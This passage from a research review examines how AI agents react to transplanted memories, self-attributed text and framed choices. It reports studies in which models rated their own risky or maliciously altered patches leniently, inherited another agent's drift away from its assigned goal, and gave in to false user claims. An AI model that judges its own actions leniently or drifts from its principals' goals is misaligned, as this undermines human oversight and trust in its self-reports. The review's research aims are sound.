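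If larger models work in the same way, asking about authorship may itself trigger the comparison. A recipient that is never asked might never compare the donor's replies with its own intentions, although its entropy could still differ.

#### Intention or mismatch

Asvin G. and Lindsey interpret the stored values as the model's intention, but these values also represent the user's request. After the swap, the model may process the conversation as if the user had asked about haggis and got an answer about pizza. It could then label that answer as prefilled because it does not fit the question, without drawing on any earlier plan. Lindsey's experiment is less open to this objection because nobody in it had asked for bread.

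Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, raise a broader doubt about tests that ask models to detect tampering with their internal states. They found that models could not reliably distinguish such tampering from changes to the input, and conclude that the models were probably detecting something unusual without identifying its source. Shiller (2026), in *LLM Introspection*, repeated concept-injection tests on many models and also found that other factors could explain much of the apparent introspection. Shiller adds that outsiders can't directly test the most promising candidates, the companies' own models.

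*Latent Introspection* (2026) reports that a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters usually denied that anyone had injected a concept, even though its internal activity showed clear signs of detection that faded in the last layers. Giving the model accurate information about how AI introspection works raised its detection rate from 0.3 to 39.9 percent and its false alarm rate by only 0.6 percentage points. The model could also often name the concept, which a vague sense that something was wrong would not explain.

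Which side is right may not matter much for a transplant, because a recipient that only detects something unusual in a donor's transcript could still discount it. The dispute matters more for predicting which transcripts will cause trouble, because a recipient can compare text with its stored intentions only at points where it would have formed an intention of its own.

### Why bare notes may offer fewer cues

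Wang and colleagues inserted text only into the assistant's side of a conversation, so any conclusion about memory notes drawn from their results is an inference. But several of the cues they found would be weaker or missing if a recipient got notes from the donor through a memory tool instead of the donor's full transcript.

In a transcript, each of the donor's replies follows a customer's message. As the recipient processes that message, it may form some intention of how to answer, which it can then compare with the reply in its own turn. The memory tool returns a note such as "Refused claim 31, receipt altered" without the conversation that led to it. The recipient never had occasion to plan that note, so it has no stored intention that the note could contradict.

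Notes also contain less of the donor's style. A short line about a receipt has little of the phrasing that revealed many of the longer insertions, and it has no opening, reasoning or reply format. The notes also appear in a tool result rather than the recipient's own turn, so the recipient has no false claim of authorship to detect unless the instructions call the notes its own. File names, unfamiliar abbreviations or a system of headings that the recipient would not have chosen can still reveal that the notes came from another agent. A large file with weeks of notes might also reveal a style that no single entry does.

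Fewer cues to authorship would not necessarily reduce resistance, which depended mainly on whether the model disagreed with the inserted position. That position may even be plainer in notes than in a transcript. For example, the note "Never refund without a receipt" omits the courtesies and reasons that surrounded the donor's decisions, and a recipient with a lenient persona could reject the rule without considering who wrote it.

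## How attribution and choice change what a model does

A recipient model can react to attributed authorship without recognizing who wrote the text. The same decision may affect the model differently depending on whose turn it appears in, who is labeled as its author, and whether the context describes it as a free choice. Most tests of these effects used conversations of one or two turns, so any conclusion about agents with weeks of memories is an inference.

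### Rating an action in one's own turn

Coding agents often review their own changes before a developer accepts them. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested whether this makes the review too lenient by showing models the same actions in different places. They define self-attribution bias as a model's tendency to rate an action as more correct or less risky when the conversation presents it as the model's own. Self-preference, by contrast, concerns choices between different texts.

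They varied two things separately. One was who had produced the action, the rating model or some other source. The other was where the rater found it:

- In the baseline, the action stood in the user's turn of a new conversation.
- In the previous-turn condition, the researchers placed it in the model's own earlier turn, and the user then asked for a rating.
- In the same-turn condition, the model produced the action and rated it in a single response.

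One test used patches, or proposed code changes, for real software bugs. The models rated how correct each patch was, and the software's own tests determined whether it worked. AUROC, here the chance that a working patch gets a higher rating than a failing one, was 0.99 in the baseline. When a model rated its own patches in its own turns, AUROC fell to 0.92 in the previous-turn condition and 0.89 in the same-turn condition. The change of format raised the ratings of failing patches more than those of working ones, which made the two harder to tell apart.

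When another model wrote the patches, AUROC stayed at 0.99 even when they appeared in the rater's own turns. But the paper is inconsistent about which model did the rating. The text says it was Claude Sonnet 4, while the plot's caption says GPT-5 rated its own patches and Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's. If the caption is right, the comparison changes the rater as well as the author.

A cross-model test is more convincing, because the models rated one another's patches as well as their own. For rater *i* and writer *j*, it measured

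$$\Delta_{ij} = \bar R_{ij}(\text{own turn}) - \bar R_{ij}(\text{user's turn})$$

where $\bar R$ is the average correctness rating. A rater's general liking for some writer's code cancels out, because the same patches appear in both terms. The increases mostly occurred where *i* and *j* were the same model, and ratings of security risk and of stories about moral dilemmas showed a similar pattern. One complication is that, according to the appendix, the raters of other models' work also learned that another model had produced it, so a label may have contributed to the difference.

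In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a confidential document leak 9 or 10 out of 10 in the baseline, but 0 when the leak was presented as its own action. In one coding test, self-attribution made a model five times as likely to approve a patch that followed malicious instructions hidden in the code. Allowing more reasoning did not consistently help.

Placing text in a model's own turn sometimes shifted the model's ratings of it even when the model had not written it. This happened with ratings of risky computer actions and with a fixed set of essays, where the average shift ranged from 0.74 points in one direction to 2.42 in the other, depending on the model. A researcher who loads a donor's transcript into the recipient's turns can therefore neither assume that the recipient will judge it neutrally nor predict the direction of any bias.

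In the previous-turn result, the researchers had pasted in a patch that the model wrote elsewhere. The result looks like loyalty to a past choice, although the model had made none in that conversation. The patch differed from another model's in its text, which was closer to what the rater would have written. Models show lower entropy on their own replies, especially in their own turns, and this is a plausible cause of the result, though Khullar and colleagues leave the mechanism open. Shared blind spots can't be the whole explanation, since models rated the same faulty patches more accurately in the user's turn.

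Suppose a researcher asks a donor and a recipient that run on different models whether the donor's refusals of refunds were justified. The donor may excuse poor decisions that the recipient criticizes. This difference could arise because the donor made the decisions or because the text in its own turn is familiar to it, so the result alone wouldn't show that choosing makes agents defend their decisions.

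### Seeing one's own answer

Unlike a patch, a one-letter answer is too short to reveal a model's habits. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, used such answers to study when models change their minds. Their main model, Gemma 3 12B, chose between two possible latitudes for a city by answering "a" or "b". A second prompt repeated the question and either showed the model's first answer in its own turn or replaced it with "xx". The user then passed on advice said to come from another model, along with a stated accuracy of 50 to 100 percent. The advice agreed, disagreed or gave no answer. The researchers had invented both the adviser and its answers. Finally, the model could change its answer.

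Averaged over all the advice, Gemma changed its answer in 32.5 percent of cases when the researchers hid its first answer and in 13.1 percent when they showed it. When the advice opposed the first answer, the rates were 85.0 percent with that answer hidden and 39.2 percent with it shown. Kumaran and colleagues call this a choice-supportive bias, a tendency to favor an option because one has chosen it.

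Part of the gap comes from random sampling. If the model gives one option a probability of 0.8 and can't see its first answer, it simply draws again, and two independent draws will differ in

$$2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 = 32\%$$

of cases without any change of view. Confidence is a better measure, because the researchers computed it from the model's probabilities rather than from the option it happened to draw. When the adviser gave no answer, Gemma's confidence in its hidden first answer was almost exactly what it should have been, with an average excess of 0.001. Showing the answer raised the excess to 0.21, although it contained no new evidence about the city.

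Two controls narrow down the cause. In one, the model had to say which of two numbers was even, and the researchers replaced its correct first answer with the wrong one. Averaged over all the advice, it changed the wrong answer in 74.5 percent of cases, compared with 8.8 percent for its real, correct answers. It therefore wasn't merely copying, though it still kept the wrong answer about a quarter of the time. In the other control, the prompt gave the latitudes of 400 fictional cities, so the model didn't have to rely on its training. Showing the model its first answer still reduced changes from 33.2 to 17.2 percent.

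Other models behaved similarly, but seeing its own answer made little difference to GPT-4o when it received opposing advice. Without advice, GPT-4o changed its answer 35.2 percent of the time when the answer was hidden and 0.7 percent of the time when it was visible. With opposing advice, it changed 87.9 percent of hidden answers and 83.8 percent of visible ones.

When the researchers told Gemma that another model of similar size had given the first answer, hiding that answer no longer made a significant difference. Gemma departed from it in 31.3 percent of cases when it was hidden and 33.2 percent when it was visible. The bias therefore depended on whose answer Gemma took it to be. A trace of having chosen the answer can't explain the bias because, by the identical-state argument, a fresh copy of Gemma reading the same prompt would be just as reluctant to change the answer.

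Choice-supportive bias also has an older meaning in psychology, the tendency to credit a chosen option with more good features than it had. *Alleviating Choice Supportive Bias in LLM with Reasoning Dependency Generation* (Zhuang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured this in four models. Its score tracks how much more a model credits positive features to the chosen option than to the rejected one, with 0 meaning no bias. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.321, GPT-4o 0.120 and DeepSeek-R1 0.057. Training on 2,500 examples that separated an option's features from whether the model had chosen it reduced the last two scores to 0.010 and 0.006.

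In a transplant, this bias could enter the record before anyone copies it. A refund agent that refused a claim might later describe the evidence of fraud in its notes as stronger than it was. The recipient would inherit the error, and comparing the recipient with the donor wouldn't expose it, because both would be reading the same notes.

### Why labels matter in some tests and hardly in others

Khullar and colleagues also tested labels. They showed models identical insecure patches in the user's turn, telling each model that it had written them, that another model had, or nothing about the author. Each model's average ratings typically differed by at most half a point across these conditions, on a ten-point scale. Yet in Gemma, a short statement about authorship had removed the whole effect.

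A third experiment falls between the first two. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) asked seven models multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. When a model answered correctly, they showed it an argument for a wrong option and asked again. The same model had written the argument in a separate session, where it was told to defend that option. In one version the argument had no stated author, and in the other a note told the model that it had produced the argument earlier when answering the same question.

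The note increased the average share of correct answers that models abandoned from 48.7 to 55.7 percent. The increase was 18.7 points for Qwen3.5-4B, 15.0 for Qwen3.5-9B and 7.0 for GPT-5.1, but less than one point for Gemma-4-26B and Llama-3.1-8B. Llama's share could not rise much because it already abandoned 97.3 percent of its correct answers.

| Experiment | Where the text stood | What the label changed | Result |
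|---|---|---|---|
| Khullar and colleagues | User's turn | Whether the author was the model, another model or unstated | Average ratings typically within 0.5 points out of 10 |
| Kumaran and colleagues | Apparently the model's own earlier turn | Author from the model to another model | The 19.4-point effect of showing the answer disappeared |
| Nikeghbal and colleagues | User's turn | Author from unstated to the model | 7.1 points more wrong switches |

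The position of the text is one likely reason for the difference. When a patch is in the user's turn, a label crediting it to the model contradicts the structure of the conversation. Kumaran and colleagues instead used a label to remove an attribution that the structure already implied. A label might cancel the effect of a turn more easily than it can create one, but neither group tested the other's arrangement.

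The amount of evidence in the text probably matters too. A model can check a patch for security holes no matter who wrote it. When the text is only the letter "b", there is no reasoning to check, so the model has little besides the author to go on when deciding how much to trust it.

Kumaran and colleagues' statement attributed the answer to another model, but it also described that model's accuracy as unknown and invited Gemma to change the other model's answer rather than its own. Some of the effect could therefore come from doubts about reliability, or from wording that made a change easier. Still, a model of similar size would probably be about as accurate as Gemma, so doubts about reliability alone are a poor reason to give its answer no weight.

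The results may also be closer than they seem. Half a point is 5 percent of a ten-point scale, but an equally small influence can change an answer completely if the model was already close to switching. This may be why labels affected answers more visibly than ratings. Closeness to switching can't explain everything, though, because GPT-5.1 and Gemma-4-26B both abandoned about 23 percent of their answers without the label but responded to it very differently.

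The label in *Who Flips?* was accurate but misleading. The models had written the arguments, but only because the researchers told them to defend a wrong option. The label omitted this instruction, so a model could reasonably take the argument for its own sincere reasoning. *Who Flips?* also didn't test crediting the argument to another named model, so some of the increase may have come from naming any competent source.

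Actual authorship had little effect here when the researchers didn't mention it. Models abandoned 50.2 percent of their correct answers after long arguments of their own and 48.6 percent after arguments by other models. This comparison mixes authorship with persuasiveness, since some models argue better than others. But it fits Khullar and colleagues' finding that models treat their own text differently mainly when it appears in their own turns.

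Notes from a memory tool also appear outside the model's turns, and the instruction to check "your memory directory" labels them as the model's own. If labels affect memories as they affected these arguments, that instruction could make a recipient rely more on a donor's conclusions, even if the notes stayed the same. The size of the effect would probably vary between models.

### Telling a model it chose the other option

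A label can also contradict what a model did. Psychologists use the term choice blindness for cases where people fail to notice that someone has swapped their choice for the option they rejected. In the original experiment, participants picked the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenters secretly handed them the other photograph. Participants noticed only 13 percent of the swaps, and many explained why they had preferred the face in front of them.

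*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) adapted this test for fifteen language models. Each model read two responses to a user, chose the better one and gave its reasons. If it chose B, the next message congratulated it on preferring A and asked what made A stronger. The model's original choice and reasons remained in the conversation.

Nine models accepted the false statement in at most 1.5 percent of trials, and the other six did so in 4.1 to 33.0 percent. Sometimes a model completely reversed its judgment. DeepSeek-V3 first criticized response A as repetitive and unhelpful, then praised it as focused and clear after the false statement. Models were more likely to accept the statement when their first preference had been weak.

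Wu then repeated the test with only the choice in the first turn and no reasons. Acceptance of false statements rose significantly in four models, and in DeepSeek-R1 it went from 1.5 to 51.7 percent. One model showed the opposite pattern, and six detected nearly every false statement with or without reasons. DeepSeek-R1 could still read its actual choice in its own turn, but the turn no longer included the reasons that contradicted the user's version.

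Wu concludes that some models check a user's statement about their choice by shallow matching against their earlier text, while others go back and compare the two responses. In a separate condition, the user correctly stated the model's choice, called the other response much better and urged the model to reconsider. Across thirteen models, the median rate of giving in was 91.4 percent. A model that accepts a false history may therefore be deferring to the user instead of misreading the record, so its agreement doesn't show what it would otherwise treat as its choice.

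A model with frozen weights has no memory of a choice other than the record, so its choice blindness can only be a failure to use that record. The amount of reasoning in a transplanted file therefore matters. A bare entry such as "Refused claim 31" would probably be easy to attribute to someone else. An entry that also includes the agent's reasons gives a recipient more material for rejecting a new attribution, at least if the recipient resembles the four models that relied on their reasons.

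### The free-choice study

*Kernels of Selfhood* (Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues, 2025), published in *PNAS*, varied whether the model had been free to choose, which none of the experiments above did. Lehr and Banaji, two of its researchers, also ran the word-association test with the names GPT and Claude. The study borrowed a method from research on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their actions and beliefs conflict. People who write an essay against their own opinion often move toward the essay's position, especially if they believe they chose to write it.

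GPT-4o wrote an essay of about 600 words that was favorable to Vladimir Putin, unfavorable to Putin or about the normal distribution in statistics. The wording of the request also varied:

- In the choice version, the prompt told the model it could "freely choose" which kind of essay to write, but added that the researchers already had enough of one kind and needed the other.
- In the no-choice version, the prompt stated that the model must write a particular kind and ended with a sentence such as "I insist you write a positive essay about Putin."

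The researchers then told GPT-4o to set the essay aside for what they described as an unrelated task, rating Putin on four seven-point scales based on its broad knowledge. Each of the six conditions had 150 conversations. The table gives the combined ratings in standard deviations from the overall average, where higher numbers are more favorable.

| Essay | No choice | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Favorable | 0.846 | 1.241 |
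| Normal distribution | −0.100 | 0.005 |
| Unfavorable | −0.913 | −1.081 |

The essays had a very large effect whether or not the prompt offered a choice. The gap between favorable and unfavorable conditions was 1.76 without a choice and 2.32 with one, so about three quarters of the larger gap was present without any mention of choice. Compared with the essays on statistics, offering a choice increased the effect of a favorable essay by 0.29 and the effect of an unfavorable one by 0.27. In more familiar units, the Harvard Gazette's *Can AI be as irrational as we are or even more so* (2025) reports that GPT-4o rated Putin's overall leadership 1.5 points higher after choosing the positive essay than after choosing the negative one.

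To check whether GPT-4o had written more persuasive essays when it had a choice, Lehr and colleagues had Claude 3.5 rate all 600 essays about Putin for quality and positivity. Adjusting for these ratings did not noticeably reduce the effect of choice. Each condition had its own essays, though, so they could still have differed in ways the ratings missed.

Sycophancy is also a poor explanation. An insistent demand for praise of Putin shifted GPT-4o's opinion of him less than a polite request did. If the model had been adopting the user's apparent opinion, the demand should have shifted it at least as much.

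#### The replies

Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, objected that the study had not ruled out an ordinary effect of context. They ran three versions of the study's first experiment, which always used the choice wording. GPT-4o wrote the essay in some conversations, and the user supplied it in others. The ratings followed the essay's position either way, even when the researchers put the whole exchange into a single message with tags showing who had written what.

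This shows that a model can move toward an essay's position without having written the essay, but it doesn't explain why offering a choice strengthened the effect, because Cummins and colleagues never compared choice with no choice. They also argue that the model doesn't meaningfully distinguish its own text from the user's, since both become part of the same context. Khullar and colleagues' results contradict that as a general claim, because the turn a patch appeared in affected its rating, and affected it more when the model had written the patch.

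In *Reply to Cummins et al*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) say they claimed only that GPT-4o mimics human dissonance, not that it is sentient. They also argue that new data refute their critics' evidence. Both sides accept that the effect works through the context. They disagree about whether to call the pattern a psychological process, which a transplant experiment doesn't need to settle.

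#### Choosing, or a context that describes a choice

The study shows that the wording of a request can change a model's later ratings, but not that the act of choosing does. By the identical-state argument, a fresh copy of GPT-4o that read the full conversation would be just as likely to give any particular rating as the copy that made the choice.

GPT-4o also had little actual choice. The prompt stated which essay the researchers needed, and they discarded and repeated the rare conversations in which GPT-4o refused part of the task, such as writing that essay. The offer of choice therefore varied between conditions, but the essay's position was effectively fixed within each one. Lehr and colleagues describe the offer as an illusion of choice.

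An outside reader's inferences could follow the same pattern. Someone who reads an essay praising Putin will infer more about the writer's opinion if they know the writer was free to criticize him than if an employer demanded the praise. Self-perception theory, one explanation of the human effect, holds that people infer their own attitudes in much the same way, from what they have done. A model that predicts what the assistant in the conversation would say next could draw the same inference. On this account, GPT-4o needs to represent the assistant as a writer with opinions, but doesn't need a memory of having decided anything.

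This makes the result more useful for transplants, because a researcher can copy a description of a choice. If the effect extends to memories, an agent that reads a record of itself refusing a claim should become stricter than one that reads the same record edited to say that a supervisor ordered the refusal. But GPT-4o is an old model, and rating a politician minutes after writing an essay is very different from handling claims for six weeks.

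The effect could still create a false difference between donor and recipient if the researcher changes the attribution while copying. In the donor's history, the offer of a free choice is addressed to the donor. If the researcher pastes that history into the recipient's context as a document, the offer appears to be addressed to another agent. The recipient then has the full record but less reason to treat the decision as evidence of its own views.

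## What agents do with another agent's history

A single answer or essay can change what a model does next, but an agent's memory may hold weeks of decisions. Several research groups have had one agent continue from another agent's long history. Most were studying cost or reliability rather than authorship, so their results show how much of the other agent's history the recipient adopts, but seldom why.

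### Swapping memories in a world of fifty agents

Alisch and colleagues built a simulated world that comes closest to a memory transplant, because all its agents run on one model, Qwen3.5-122B. In a separate run, they added an agent with a strongly authoritarian persona to the fifty ordinary agents. They then copied memory stores in both directions between this agent and twenty of the ordinary ones, while each agent kept its own persona prompt.

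The researchers did this with copies of the agents from ten points in the run. Each copy completed 40 tasks, which yielded 105 measures of personality and behavior. The researchers then calculated each agent's distance from the center of the ordinary agents' scores, on a scale where 1 is the farthest the unaltered authoritarian agent got. Ordinary agents average more than 0 because they are scattered around the center.

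| Persona prompt | Memory store | Average distance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 0.187 |
| Ordinary | Authoritarian | 0.604 |
| Authoritarian | Ordinary | 0.567 |
| Authoritarian | Authoritarian | 0.898 |

The authoritarian memories moved the recipients this share of the way to the donor:

$$\frac{0.604 - 0.187}{0.898 - 0.187} = \frac{0.417}{0.711} \approx 0.59$$

By the same calculation, the authoritarian persona with ordinary memories covered 53 percent of the distance. Memory therefore had a slightly larger effect than persona, and its effect was larger in 15 of the 20 pairs.

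The 59 percent figure is approximate, partly because it is based on distances, which don't show direction. In the researchers' plot of the scores, the recipients fall between the ordinary agents and the donor, so they moved broadly toward the donor. But if the ordinary agents' scatter is unrelated to the shift, the two combine like the perpendicular sides of a right triangle, and the share rises to about 65 percent. The single donor was also rather extreme, and a milder agent's memories might have had less effect.

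### What the missing 41 percent could be

The donor and the recipients ran on the same frozen weights, so by the identical-state argument, the rest of the gap must come from differences in the text they read. The obvious difference is the persona prompt. Another is the conversation history. The researchers swapped only the memory store in this test, so the recipients lacked the donor's history, which may have carried some of the donor's attitudes. Discounting could contribute only indirectly, if a recipient's persona made the donor's notes read as foreign.

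The reverse transplants allow a rough check of whether recipients discount another agent's memories. With ordinary memories, the authoritarian persona added 0.380 to an agent's distance. If the effects of persona and memory simply add up, removing that persona from the donor should leave 0.898 − 0.380 = 0.518. The recipients scored 0.604, so they kept more of the donor's character than expected, not less as discounting would imply. The authoritarian memories also made a difference of 0.417 under an ordinary persona but only 0.331 under the persona that wrote them. If recipients had discounted foreign notes, one would expect the memories to make less difference under the ordinary persona.

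The check has a weakness, though, because the authoritarian agent with ordinary memories was also reading notes it had not written. If it discounted them, it stayed more authoritarian than it otherwise would have, and its score of 0.567 is too high. Suppose, as a made-up example, that it would have scored 0.45 without discounting. The persona would then add only 0.263, the prediction for the recipients would rise to 0.635, and their actual score of 0.604 would suggest mild discounting.

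Scores for both personas with blank memories would help settle this, but Alisch and colleagues left the first checkpoint, when the memories were still empty, out of their averages. The scale may also not be additive, since a second push in the same direction could add less distance than the first. The persona prompt alone could therefore explain the missing 41 percent, but some discounting is still possible.

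### Restarting the world with exchanged histories

The agents completed the 40 tasks outside the simulated world. To test whether a transplant also changes what they do inside it, the researchers restarted the world from its final state and ran it for another 24 hours. In the first run, an ordinary agent kept its persona prompt but received the authoritarian agent's memory store and conversation history. A second run did the reverse, and a run with no transplant served as the control.

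Agents in this world narrate their reasoning before they act or end a turn. The researchers compared the words in this narration using a similarity score that gives distinctive words more weight, where 0 means no overlap. The ordinary agent's narration scored 0.47 against the donor's and 0.01 against its own in the control run. All 45 of its turns were closer to the donor's narration. In the reverse exchange, all 43 turns were closer to the ordinary agent's narration, at 0.22 compared with 0.06.

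These results are weaker evidence than they seem. The authoritarian agent had fallen silent before the restart, and in the control run it narrated but never acted. The agent that received its history never acted either. An agent whose conversation shows it repeatedly deciding to do nothing will probably keep deciding that, in much the same words, so 45 turns from one such run amount to far fewer than 45 independent tests. The authoritarian agent did act after receiving the ordinary agent's history, but only 4 times, compared with 49 for the ordinary agent in the control run.

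An exchange between two active agents, Leonard and Jacquelynn, is more informative. In the control run, Jacquelynn sent 53 messages addressed to particular agents, all to Jacquelynn's regular partner. With Leonard's memories and conversation, Jacquelynn sent 1,148, of which 10 percent went to that partner and 37 percent went to Leonard's former partners.

The researchers then scored each agent on a scale where 0 means it behaved as it did in its own control run and 1 means it behaved as the donor did in the donor's control run. They averaged the scores of four agents with exchanged memories and conversations and two with exchanged persona prompts.

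| Behavior | Memory and conversation exchanged | Persona prompts exchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Use of private messages rather than public posts | 0.93 | 0.13 |
| Wording of the narration | 0.59 | −0.9 |
| Personality traits expressed | 0.53 | −0.05 |
| Number of actions | 0.54 | 0.54 |

The recipients evidently adopted much more than the donor's opinions. But the researchers transferred the memory store and the conversation together, so the effect of the memory store alone is unknown. A recipient could continue the style and habits of the donor's replies in the conversation without using the memory store.

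Other agents' reactions also complicate a live test. Mary, who had been Leonard's regular partner, sent Leonard 574 messages in the control run. After the exchange, she sent Leonard none and sent 30 to Jacquelynn, who now had Leonard's history. If a recipient behaves like the donor, other agents may soon treat it like the donor, which reinforces the behavior. Only the first few turns after a restart are largely free of this feedback.

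### Behavior transfer between models

Changing the model makes the authorship difference much larger. In *New Model, Old Habits*, the new model receives the full record of earlier work sessions, including the old model's reasoning. In one task, an agent buys six compatible products, one per session, within a shared budget. In the other tasks, it plans trips for a growing group of travelers and answers questions through a series of web searches.

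The researchers used three pairs of models: Qwen3.5-4B with Qwen3.5-27B, Qwen3.5-4B with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and Qwen3.5-27B with Gemma-4-31B. They swapped the models about a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through a task. To measure behavior transfer, meaning the recipient's adoption of the source's habits, they calculated

$$\pi_{X \to Y} = \frac{v_{X \to Y} - v_Y}{v_X - v_Y}$$

Here $v_X$ is the source's average on a given habit when it has its own history, $v_Y$ is the recipient's average with its own history, and $v_{X \to Y}$ is the recipient's average with the source's history. The result is 0 if the recipient's average doesn't change and 1 if it matches the source's.

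For example, Qwen3.5-4B used 3.82 words per product search and Qwen3.5-27B used 8.18. When the larger model inherited the smaller one's history, the shift was 0.85, and its searches shrank to about 4.5 words. When the smaller model inherited the larger one's history, the shift was 0.94, and its searches grew to about 7.9 words. Swaps between Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma, which are closer in ability, also produced large shifts. But the researchers mostly chose habits that clearly separated the two Qwen models, so these numbers do not describe behavior in general.

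The formula is also a limited measure of discounting. A model that ignored an inherited history would behave as it does with no history, which may differ from how it behaves with its own. The study did not include a no-history condition, so a shift of 0.85 shows strong adoption but is not the weight *w* from the earlier equation for the naive estimate.

#### Is it only a matter of inheriting mistakes?

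A strong model's history usually contains more successes, which could help the recipient directly. In the shopping task, for example, a compatible product is easier to find if the earlier purchases were right. The researchers compared how much stronger the source was than the recipient with how much the recipient gained or lost from inheriting the source's history. The correlation across model pairs and tasks was 0.93. It was 0.91 when they kept only the cases where both histories had the same successes and failures in every earlier session.

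Both quantities subtract the recipient's own score, so chance errors in that score alone would produce some correlation. The direction of the effect is more convincing. Even when the histories had matched successes, weak models generally did better with a strong model's history, and strong models did worse with a weak model's. But two failed purchases can leave different products in the basket, so the recipients did not start from identical situations.

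An agent can also do worse with its own history than with another agent's. On a set of physics problems, DeepSeek scored 44.9 percent when given its own earlier sessions and 52.7 percent when given those of the much weaker Qwen3.5-4B. Nearly all the gain came from cases where DeepSeek's own history contained an answer that had exceeded the length limit. DeepSeek was less likely to exceed the limit again after reading Qwen's history instead. It seems to imitate the text in its context, regardless of who wrote it.

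#### Removing the reasoning or summarizing the history

The researchers also tested two edited forms of the history. Pruning deleted the source's reasoning but kept its actions and their results. Summarizing replaced each session with a short account written by Qwen3.5-27B. The table gives the shifts for two habits in the shopping task when the two Qwen models swapped histories.

| Habit | Recipient | Full history | Pruned | Summarized |
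|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words per search | Qwen3.5-27B | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.46 |
| Words per search | Qwen3.5-4B | 0.94 | 0.44 | −0.17 |
| Mentions of the budget in reasoning | Qwen3.5-27B | 0.89 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Mentions of the budget in reasoning | Qwen3.5-4B | 0.70 | −0.03 | −0.02 |

Pruning mostly removed reasoning habits and had less effect on search length, which the recipient could still see. This is more consistent with the recipient imitating examples than with it generally trusting or distrusting the source.

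Transferring less of the history helped or hurt depending on which model took over. When Qwen3.5-27B took over from Qwen3.5-4B, summarizing the history raised its average success from 23.7 to 29.9 percent. When the 4B model took over from the 27B model, it averaged 28.6 percent with the full history, 14.7 percent with summaries and 12.5 percent with pruning. The strong model's reasoning evidently contained information or examples that the weak model needed.

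Familiar wording is unlikely to be the main reason the summaries helped. Qwen3.5-27B wrote all of them, so it might have benefited from reading its own wording, but DeepSeek gained almost as much from them when it took over from Qwen3.5-4B, rising from 38.6 to 43.8 percent.

A summary can also introduce behavior that neither model had. In the web search task, Qwen3.5-4B averaged about three searches per session with its own history and Qwen3.5-27B about four. After receiving summaries of each other's sessions, both made roughly eight to ten. A researcher who summarized only the recipient's copy of a memory could mistake an effect of the summary for an effect of choice or authorship.

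### Goal drift inherited from a weaker agent

An agent can inherit a disregard for its instructions as well as habits of work. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, had agents manage a simulated investment fund. The system prompt told them to maximize profit, while messages from stakeholders pressed them to favor environmentally friendly stocks. The researchers measured drift from the assigned goal as

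$$GD_t = 0.5 - 0.5\left(\frac{B_{\text{system}} - B_{\text{misaligned}}}{B_{\text{total}}}\right)$$

where $B_{\text{system}}$ is the money in stocks that serve the assigned goal and $B_{\text{misaligned}}$ is the money in stocks that serve the other one. If the agent has invested everything, the score is simply the share in the wrong stocks. With 30 percent in profitable stocks and 70 percent in green ones, it is 0.7.

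GPT-4o-mini, an older model, drifted from its goal over 30 steps, while seven newer models and variants showed almost no drift. The researchers then had the newer models continue for ten steps from the history of one run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but had trouble returning to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently.

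Part of the models' drift came from the portfolio they inherited rather than from an inherited attitude. In a longer test, where the system prompt called for a change of goal partway through, most models put new money into the right stocks but did not sell the wrong ones GPT-4o-mini had bought. The drift score counts both new purchases and unsold stocks. In a second simulation, in which agents ordered patients in an emergency room queue, most models recovered fully after taking over from GPT-4o-mini. The researchers suggest that sorting a queue is simpler than managing a fund. The queue task also leaves the new agent fewer earlier decisions to undo.

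#### Why the goal-reversal test does not settle the question

Menon and colleagues also tested whether models are more likely to persist in an old course when their own messages set it. Models might do so if they recognize and favor their own text, as Panickssery and colleagues suggested in 2024. In the goal-reversal test, each model first pursued profit for 15 steps. The researchers then changed the goal in the system prompt to reducing emissions, and the same model continued for ten steps with its history intact.

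Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch. The reasoning version of Sonnet usually switched, and the GPT and Gemini models reliably did.

This test shows how models behave with their own history, $Y_r(h_r)$, when it conflicts with a new goal. The hypothesis is about how that differs from their behavior with another agent's history, $Y_r(h_r) - Y_r(h_d)$, but the test did not measure $Y_r(h_d)$. Sonnet may have kept pursuing profit because it favored its own earlier messages. It may equally have been following 15 steps of consistent examples, and would have done the same if another agent had written them.

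The runs that began with GPT-4o-mini can't provide the missing comparison. In those runs, the old model had departed from a goal that stayed the same, whereas in the goal-reversal test each model had mostly followed its instructions until the researchers changed them. The two experiments also differed in the length of the history, the portfolio and the measure of success.

A matched foreign history would contain the same market data, messages and trades as Sonnet's own, over the same 15 steps, but in another model's wording. In an invented example, Sonnet fails to switch in nine of ten runs with its own history. If it also failed in nine of ten with the matched history, authorship would not explain the failure, but if it failed in only four, that would support the hypothesis that Sonnet recognizes its own text. Without the matched runs for comparison, even a model that never switches is not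 evidence of self-recognition.

The existing results give the hypothesis little support. The standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash followed GPT-4o-mini's drift but abandoned its own earlier course as soon as the prompt changed. A strong bias toward its own text would more likely produce the opposite pattern, though the two tests differ too much for a firm conclusion.

### Following the most similar experience

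The agents in these experiments read their histories in full or in summary. Many other agents search a large store and read only the few entries that best match the current task. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied three agents of this kind. One answered questions about medical records, one planned a car's path, and one classified attacks on a network. Each memory paired an earlier task with what an agent had done, and the agents retrieved between one and four of these pairs for each new task.

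Xiong and colleagues found that the more a new task resembled the retrieved one, the more the agent's response resembled the retrieved response. They call this experience-following. Similar tasks often have similar right answers, so the correlation alone doesn't show that the agents were copying.

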